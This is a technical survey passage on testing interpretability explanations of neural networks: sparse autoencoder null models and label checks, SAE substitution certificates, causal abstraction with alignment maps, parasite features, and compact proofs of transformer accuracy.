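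A score is informative only if it is low when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using networks with random weights as a null model. They fitted SAEs to trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each feature from texts that activate it, and the score measured how well these descriptions identified the activating tokens.

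The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on small models. In a control experiment, replacing each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred reduced the score to nearly chance.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which token it receives. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires for one particular word, and such features are easy to describe, which may explain the result of the control. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in random models. So trained models have features that random ones lack, but the usual score doesn't detect the difference.

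Recurrence distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the scores for the features' descriptions could remain high.

One can also randomise the dictionary instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts had to keep their random starting values. In one version, the features' directions could move, but only within about 37° of where they started. It nearly matched ordinary SAEs on several standard measures:

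- Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90.
- It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.
- It did as well or better in a test that edits one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves other facts alone.

This null model is weaker than it sounds, because a direction that has moved by 37° has a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, which makes these dictionaries far from random. When the directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The results still show that a high score is poor evidence for the exact directions in a dictionary.

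Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. With far more features than dimensions, many different combinations of features add up to nearly the same vector, so an SAE can reconstruct a vector well without finding the combination that produced it.

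### Trying to refute a label

Even a feature that appears in every run can have the wrong label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies often found such features by comparing worked-out solutions with ordinary text. But worked-out solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature for those words would pass the same comparison.

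For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the team took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They identified the tokens that activated each feature most, put a few of them into ordinary text, and measured the change:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with the tokens} - \text{mean activation without them}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to the tokens, counting every feature with a statistically significant increase of at least $d = 0.2$, a small effect. If activations follow a bell curve, at $d = 0.2$ a text with the tokens activates the feature more strongly than a text without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of candidates reached $d = 0.8$, where this happens about 71% of the time. These results therefore don't show that up to 90%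 of the features are simply word detectors.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detects. It then wrote texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It found counterexamples for all 248 features within the limit of ten rounds. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

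They offer an explanation based on the sparsity penalty. Suppose that a reasoning text contributes a strength of 1 along a direction for the word "wait", plus 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that reflect the reasoning itself. Together, those 100 contributions form a vector of length 1, as long as the one for the word. With an ideal dictionary and a penalty of λ = 0.2, the best code reduces each strength by 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the word and 0 for every reasoning direction. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the example shows how sparsity can favour a simple cue over a complex process that accompanies it.

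The label "reasoning" failed for all 248 candidate features. This does not show that the features are artefacts, since a model may well have a real feature for "Let's break down". Nor does it show that the model lacks representations of reasoning, because they may be spread over many features. The standard was also strict, so it would be useful to know how many features with an uncontroversial label, such as French text, would pass ten rounds of the same testing.

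More modest labels, such as those that state only which output tokens a feature promotes, can pass a causal test. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the weights of the SAE and the language model to predict these tokens. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In 88–100% of pairs, removing one of these features changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did.

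### Running the model through the dictionary

Another test, which Bushnaq's estimate relied on, replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and lets the rest of the model continue from there. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this into a certificate. Let $M$ be the original model and $M_S$ the model with the reconstruction inserted. Let $M_G$ be the same as $M_S$, except that it may use only a pool $G$ of features collected beforehand from separate calibration text. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $N$ test sequences, the original model's expected loss $R(M)$ satisfies

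$$R(M) \le \hat R(M_G) + \hat\varepsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

- $\hat R(M_G)$ is the measured loss of the model restricted to the pool.
- $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average size of the difference in loss between $M$ and $M_S$.
- $\hat\eta$ is the share of test inputs that need a feature outside the pool.
- $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses.
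- The last term allows for the limited number of test sequences.

The loss of $M$ can exceed that of $M_S$ by at most the difference between them. $M_S$ and $M_G$ differ only when the pool lacks a feature, and then by at most Δ. We can use a standard inequality for averages to draw conclusions about new text from the three measurements.

The bound assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the kind of text the claim is about, and that the model, the SAE and the pool are fixed before testing. It also requires a limit on the loss, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtain by mixing each prediction equally with a uniform guess. They tested on 32-token sequences of English web text, so the certificate doesn't cover long conversations.

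For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B and about 5,000 sequences, the four terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 1.06 bits per token, which add up to a bound of 8.24. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 16.97 bits. The original model's measured loss is 5.30 bits, and applying the same inequality directly to that model gives a bound of 5.59. Using the SAE is therefore a poor way to bound the model's loss, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge, but they use it because a direct bound gives no information about the SAE.

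The certificate's bound uses a measurement, $\hat\varepsilon$, of how much the SAE changes the model's behaviour, but doesn't limit that change. A lemma in the proof limits its true average, which for layer 30 is at most about 1.2 bits per token at 95% confidence. This limit seems the more useful figure for judging the dictionary.

Beating uniform guessing is also a low standard, as a comparison of layers shows. The original model's loss is 5.3 bits throughout:

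| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Loss with the SAE inserted | Same most likely next token | Bound with unlimited test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 bits | 0.8% | 26.3 bits |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 18% | 17.0 bits |
| 24 | 7.9 bits | 47% | 10.7 bits |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 67% | 7.2 bits |

No amount of test data would bring the bound for layers 4 to 16 below uniform guessing. The bound for layer 30 is well below it, but inserting the SAE there still changes the most likely next token a third of the time. The test may cause some of the damage, because it keeps only the 64 strongest features even if the SAE was not designed for that limit. The layers differed much less in GPT-2.

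Substitution can't identify the right features either, because any invertible change of coordinates would pass the test perfectly, even if none of the new coordinates meant anything.

### Reconstruction, behaviour and recurrence

The results support testing reconstruction, preserved behaviour and the recurrence of features separately, because a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another. The three SAEs that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data missed over 90% of the true features. ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had hardly any unstable features but reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs.

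Reconstruction error can also fail to predict how much a model's behaviour changes, because squared distance weights errors equally in every direction, while later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed reconstruction errors through Llama and found that errors from early layers grew severely within one or two further layers, while errors from late layers hardly grew. SAEs that preserve behaviour also may not learn the same features. With SAEs trained on 25 million tokens, the model predicted text nearly as well as with the reference SAE, but they shared few closely matching features with the reference.

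The demands are still related in practice, since the stable features in GPT-2 account for most of the reconstruction and prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. This method needs several training runs, so it doesn't show that a single run can achieve both.

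### Useful without being unique

A defender of SAEs can reply that a tool doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The chessboard puzzle has short proofs that use colours and others that swap pairs of dominoes, and nobody asks which use the true variables. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful decomposition instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

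The reply is reasonable, but showing that SAEs are useful then requires comparing them with simpler tools. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept directly from the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes on a large collection of datasets. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage.

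Success at probing is also weak evidence that a dictionary is good. Korznikov and colleagues built probes that use only the best feature for a concept, and these were about 72% accurate with trained SAEs and 69% with partly random ones. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 had 73,728 features, and among that many, some feature will match almost any concept by chance.

The evidence on steering models with SAE features is more favourable. SAEs had performed poorly on an earlier benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose the features' labels by a different method, and SAEs then performed as well as the benchmark's version of LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the labels.

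The tests a dictionary has to pass depend on what someone wants to conclude from it. For steering, the intervention only has to work. If an auditor notices a suspicious feature and then confirms the behaviour by experiment, it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have contained that feature. But if the auditor finds no feature for deception and concludes that the model doesn't represent deception, the conclusion depends on the dictionary being complete. Another seed might have produced the missing feature, or the concept might be spread over many features, as reasoning may be.

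## How much freedom can the mapping from network to explanation have?

A list of features describes what a language model may represent, but an explanation of how the model reaches its answers also needs an algorithm. Showing that a network carries out a proposed algorithm requires an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. A map that is too rigid can miss an algorithm that the network uses, while one that is too flexible can make the network appear to use algorithms that it doesn't.

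The usual test comes from a theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm explains a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Let $N_i(x)$ be the state of the network when it processes the input $x$ under the intervention $i$, and let τ translate the network's states and interventions into those of the algorithm $A$. The condition is

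$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input and every permitted intervention. A verifier's abstraction only has to cover everything the network can do, but here the two sides have to agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe many interpretability methods in these terms, including circuit analysis, steering and sparse autoencoders.

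### Swapping part of a computation

In one task with four inputs, the answer is "yes" if $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use tasks like this to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and then checks whether they are equal.

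Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built ReLU network that works this way. In a version for whole numbers from 0 to 9, the first layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to $B_1$. The other two correspond to $B_2$. With $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, the remaining layers compute

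$$y = |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)$$

and the network answers "yes" if $y$ is zero or negative.

An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*, and replaces part of the base's activations with the source's. Here the swap concerns the two neurons for the first pair:

| | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 5, 2, 4) | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.02 | no |
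| Source (1, 4, 3, 3) | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.03 | no |
| Base with the source's $h_1, h_2$ | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | −3.95 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this result because the swap changes $B_1$ from true to false, $B_2$ is already false, and the algorithm outputs "yes" when the two values are equal. Since the network outputs "no" for both original inputs, it can't have produced the "yes" by copying either output. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

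### Searching for the right directions

A trained network rarely keeps its variables in separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that should answer "yes" only if two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

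The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. If we treat $h_1$ as the counterpart of $x_1$, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap replaces −0.34 with 0.60. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "no". The algorithm outputs "yes", because both of its variables are now 1. If we first rotate the activations back by 20°, the two coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every swap gives the same answer as the algorithm. The network therefore follows the algorithm, but a test limited to single neurons would reject that explanation.

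*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons and the search reserves $k$ directions for one variable, written as the rows of a matrix $R$. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With base activations $h_b$ and source activations $h_s$, the swap produces

$$h' = h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

This replaces the base's components along the $k$ directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only $R$, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The search therefore uses the algorithm's answers as training data, which matters once the map is more flexible than a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) formulates the method for a general invertible map, with some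 directions set aside for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

On the four-input task, Geiger and colleagues found an alignment with 100% accuracy in a trained network. They also reached 100% with a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The variable they aligned there was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a closer look showed that the directions for this variable stored the identities of the two words and not the relation between them, so the perfect score had not established what the model represented.

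### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer. They prove that any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
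2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. This holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

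The case of a single variable, $B_1$, shows why. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can determine the input from them, run the proposed algorithm on it, and write the value of $B_1$ into one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep the input's identity.

Suppose a swap then sets $B_1$ to false for the base (5, 5, 2, 4). The coordinates now combine this input's identity with a value of $B_1$ that the input never produces. The map must turn this combination back into activations, and we can use any activations that no other combination uses. We pick ones for which the rest of the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

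Here the map computes the whole algorithm. The network provides only a way to identify the input and a way to produce each answer, and the swap may put the network into a state that no real input would cause.

As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar arguments against the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the computation's states. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The new theorem is stronger because its maps meet this requirement.

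### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of map: one that picks individual neurons, one that rotates the layer, and one that is a reversible neural network.

The network for the four-input task had three layers. With rotations, accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores $B_1$ and $B_2$. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where they are stored. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

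Not every algorithm could be matched in practice. One proposed algorithm copies $x_1$ into its intermediate variable and then computes the answer. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained $x_1$ but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

The other experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

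With the nonlinear map, the alignment was perfect for models of every size before any training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, though less accurately than before. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. As with the sparse autoencoders fitted to random transformers, a high score was not evidence that the network had learned anything.

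### The dilemma about linear maps

In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training, which makes rotations look like the natural remedy. But allowing only rotations assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions, and how networks store variables is one of the things researchers want to find out. A rotation will miss a variable stored in some other way. More general maps could catch it, but the test may then pass even for networks that don't use the variable at all. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

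Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but they know of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable nonlinearly. This is some support for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear representations after seeing the Pythia results, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

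Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a concept on its own instead of finding it in the network. Some proposed testing whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and some proposed reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, but the field never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

### Explanations have to work on new inputs

The map in the proof can treat every input separately, which is an extreme case of overfitting, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the Pythia task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another, and accuracy was low. Their main results also came from held-out sentences, but they didn't separate the names in this way. An ordinary split into training and test data is therefore too weak a check,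 and the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in some way that the proposed algorithm ignores.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem covers, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation, since an explanation should help predict what the system will do in new situations.

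Suppose a child solves the four-input task with shapes and faces, and our explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to manage a version with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, the variable we called "the second pair matches" meant at most "these two faces match". We can test explanations of networks in the same way. In work by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to variants of a task.

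They also build an example of a description that passes the minimal test but explains little. A circuit computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer $D_2$ directly from all four inputs, without using $D_1$. No part of the circuit compares the second pair on its own. But if we define $B_1 = D_1$ and let $B_2$ be true when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, then $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair matches. In these new variables, the circuit follows the obvious algorithm. However, to set $B_1$ to false, we have to set $D_1$ to false and also rewire $D_2$ to report whether the second pair differs.

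Which maps we should allow therefore depends on what it means for part of a network to represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions: the part carries information about a property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong about the property. The last condition is hard to meet if any algorithm is allowed. Suppose a network treats 6 and 9 as equal. An algorithm whose variable means "the pair matches or consists of a 6 and a 9" fits the network perfectly, so under that algorithm the network makes no error. To say that the network misrepresents 6 and 9 as matching, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, whose variable means "the pair matches", even though it fits slightly worse.

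This reply replaces a rule about which maps are allowed with a test that an alignment can fail, which seems an improvement. How much freedom the mapping can have can then vary with the purpose. A linear map may suit one kind of network but be too narrow for another, and someone still has to decide which new inputs an explanation should cover.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a rule that no competent English model follows, in which a verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman". Suppose a layer has a coordinate $n$ that makes the next verb plural when $n$ is positive and singular when $n$ is negative, and another coordinate $g$ that is −1 for men and +1 for women. Nothing later in the network uses $g$.

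Swapping $g$ between two sentences does nothing. Now describe the same two numbers by $g$ and $w = n - g$, which is an invertible linear change of variables. A sentence about one man has $g = -1$ and $n = -1$, so $w = 0$. Replace $g$ with +1, from a sentence about a woman, keep $w$ at 0, and translate back:

$$n = w + g = 0 + 1 = 1$$

The model now writes a plural verb. This happens only because holding $w$ fixed forces $n$ to change along with $g$, but it makes it look as if gender controls the verb. A *parasite feature* is a false variable of this kind, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

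Such a link is possible whenever the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation inside them. Suppose the map adds $k$ times the difference along the separating direction to the steering direction. Two inputs from different groups differ by at least $2\delta$ along the former, so the output is sure to change if $2k\delta$ exceeds $m + t$, where $m$ is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction and $t$ is the threshold beyond which the output is settled. Two inputs from the same group differ by at most $s$, and the output should stay the same. This is guaranteed if $ks$ is less than $e$, the smallest distance between any state and the threshold. Both conditions hold if

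$$\frac{m+t}{2\delta} < k < \frac{e}{s}$$

and a suitable $k$ exists exactly when the left side is smaller than the right. This is the condition in their theorem for invertible linear maps. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The gender rule is easy to reject because the model doesn't follow it on ordinary sentences. Two-digit addition is a harder case because a model could well compute a carried one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 has none. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations fail to align it with a carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear change within two of the rotated directions. With this small extra freedom, swaps had a strong effect.

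Several checks suggest that the resulting variable is a parasite. One direction in the two-dimensional plane separated sums with a carry from those without, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned. The carry signal could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, although a real carry in these sums always adds 10. Removing the plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%.

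The small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The definition also requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the model, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer only informal signs of this, such as concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Earlier work by Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. Critics replied that an explanation that uses such a direction is not necessarily false. Parasite features are a broader class than these illusions, because the separating direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model.

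An interchange score should therefore come with other tests. Removing the proposed variable should damage the behaviour it explains, and the direction that encodes its value should line up with the direction through which it affects that behaviour.

### Several explanations for one small network

Restricting the map to individual neurons avoids the trick with $w$, but doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every possibility.

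The study tested both of the usual routes to an explanation. One starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. XOR can be computed by more than one algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The study tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. The other route starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then works out what its neurons compute. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

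Whether non-uniqueness is a problem depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues say that one can accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. But if two explanations place a variable in different neurons, someone monitoring that variable would watch different neurons depending on which explanation they used. Non-uniqueness is also a separate problem from parasites, because an alignment between a network and an algorithm could be a parasite even if it were the only one.

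For a larger network, there may be no fixed algorithm that both fits and is informative. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They could locate each number separately in the first four layers. Between those layers and the eleventh, algorithms that first add two of the numbers fitted only partly. An algorithm that computes the whole sum in one step fitted perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't specify the order of the additions. They therefore combine several algorithms and let the input determine which one applies, leaving some inputs without a detailed explanation. Demanding higher accuracy reduces how many inputs the combination explains, so an accuracy figure should be accompanied by the number of inputs it covers.

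Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without naming that algorithm. For each network, they create variants by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, so the variants should still follow the same algorithm. They count the two networks as equivalent if the second network's activations resemble those of the first network's variants about as closely as the first network's own activations do, and the same holds with the networks swapped.

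They tested this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task with Juana and Kristi, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies of their circuits. If a small model and a large one are equivalent, researchers may need to interpret only the small one. The method still requires determining which parts of a network don't matter, and it measures similarity up to linear transformations, so its results still depend on which maps are permitted.

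### Changes of variables that keep the causal meaning

Some freedom in the map is harmless. If a concept such as position in a plane occupies two coordinates of a learned representation, rotating the axes within the plane changes both numbers, but setting the whole position still has the same effect. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine exactly how far this freedom extends.

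Suppose a network's coordinates are divided into blocks that already form a valid causal abstraction, each concept depends on one block, and interventions set whole blocks to fixed values. Then any invertible change within each block preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves them, as long as we track which coordinates belong to which concept. Any change of variables other than these two kinds and their combinations breaks at least one such abstraction.

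If a change of variables mixes two blocks, setting a concept to a fixed value may no longer mean setting one new variable to a fixed value. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be separate yes-or-no concepts, and let the new variables be $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where ⊕ means XOR. Recovering $x_1$ now requires both new variables, and setting it to 0 means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. The change from $n$ to $n - g$ in the gender example mixes two blocks in the same way.

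The result is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose features can vary between training runs. If two runs find the same plane but different axes within it, setting a single feature can mean different things in the two dictionaries, but setting the whole plane can mean the same thing in both if the values are translated between the axes. Zaghw and colleagues therefore recommend complete blocks, such as this plane, as the stable units of intervention.

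The researchers tested this on artificial data generated from two pairs of numbers. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then translated an edit to one concept in the reference model into an edit of the matching block in each of the four. The outputs came close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. The design suited the theory, because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data and the researchers had labelled examples for identifying the blocks.

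The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given and doesn't test whether the network uses them. If someone chose $g$ and $n - g$ as the original blocks, the theorem would preserve the parasite's causal meaning just as well as a real feature's.

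## Does understanding a network's mechanism make proofs about it shorter?

Intervention tests compare an explanation with a network on a sample of inputs, and a flexible enough alignment map can pass them without matching anything the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing an explanation by using it in a proof about all inputs. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any explanation, but that proof is very long. An explanation that captures how the network works should lead to a much shorter proof with nearly the same result.

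"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers have one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward layers, and they differ only in their random seeds. On average, they answer 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences correctly.

Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem states that, for any weights, the calculation returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. Running the calculation on one network's weights gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, since a checker has to repeat them. Because the theorem holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation of the network's mechanism can make the bound too low but never too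 high. The team compared 102 such calculations.

### Attention, copying and a direct path

The network gives its answer at the last position, where three parts of it determine the scores of the 64 possible answers:

- The attention part decides how much weight each of the four numbers gets.
- The copying part turns each number, in proportion to its weight, into scores for the answers.
- The direct path adds scores that depend only on the last number.

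In the trained networks, a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a 40 gets roughly 480 times as much weight as a 35. In the matrix of attention scores, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The copying part gives the highest score to the number it receives, except for numbers below about 7, and only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

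### How each insight removes cases

Pick a sequence $t_1, \dots, t_4$ and a wrong answer $c$. Let $s(t)$ be the attention score of the number $t$, $v_c(t)$ the amount by which copying $t$ favours $c$ over the right answer, and $d_c$ the same amount for the direct path. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the lead of $c$ over the right answer is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\, v_c(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}} + d_c$$

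The network is right if this is negative for every $c$. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, doesn't change the sign and gives

$$\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\big(v_c(t_i) + d_c\big)$$

This sum has a separate term for each number, which makes most sequences redundant. In the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, for example, the terms for 12 and 31 add up to at most twice the larger term. So if $c$ beats the right answer on this sequence, it also does so on 50, 12, 12, 7 or on 50, 31, 31, 7. A network that gets both of those right must therefore get the original right too. This means the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than $64^3$ such triples, or about 262,000. Order has small effects, so the proof assumes the worst order in each case. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

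The sub-cubic proofs check pairs of numbers instead of triples, which requires understanding what the network learned. The network gives very little weight to a third number well below the largest, so the proof can assume the most harmful such number without weakening the result much. If the third number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

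Assuming the worst about several things separately can produce impossible combinations. Suppose one quantity is 0 when a switch is off and 10 when it is on, and another is 10 when it is off and 0 when it is on, give or take 1. Their sum is never below 9. Minimising each one separately gives −1, because this treats the switch as off for one quantity and on for the other. (Boxes fail in the same way when they ignore how two neurons vary together.) The remedy is to move the second quantity's average for each switch setting into the first quantity. The first is then 10 in both settings, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is 9. This refinement doubles the bound of the sub-cubic proof:

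| Proof | What it goes through | Operations | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | Triples of numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the refinement | Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

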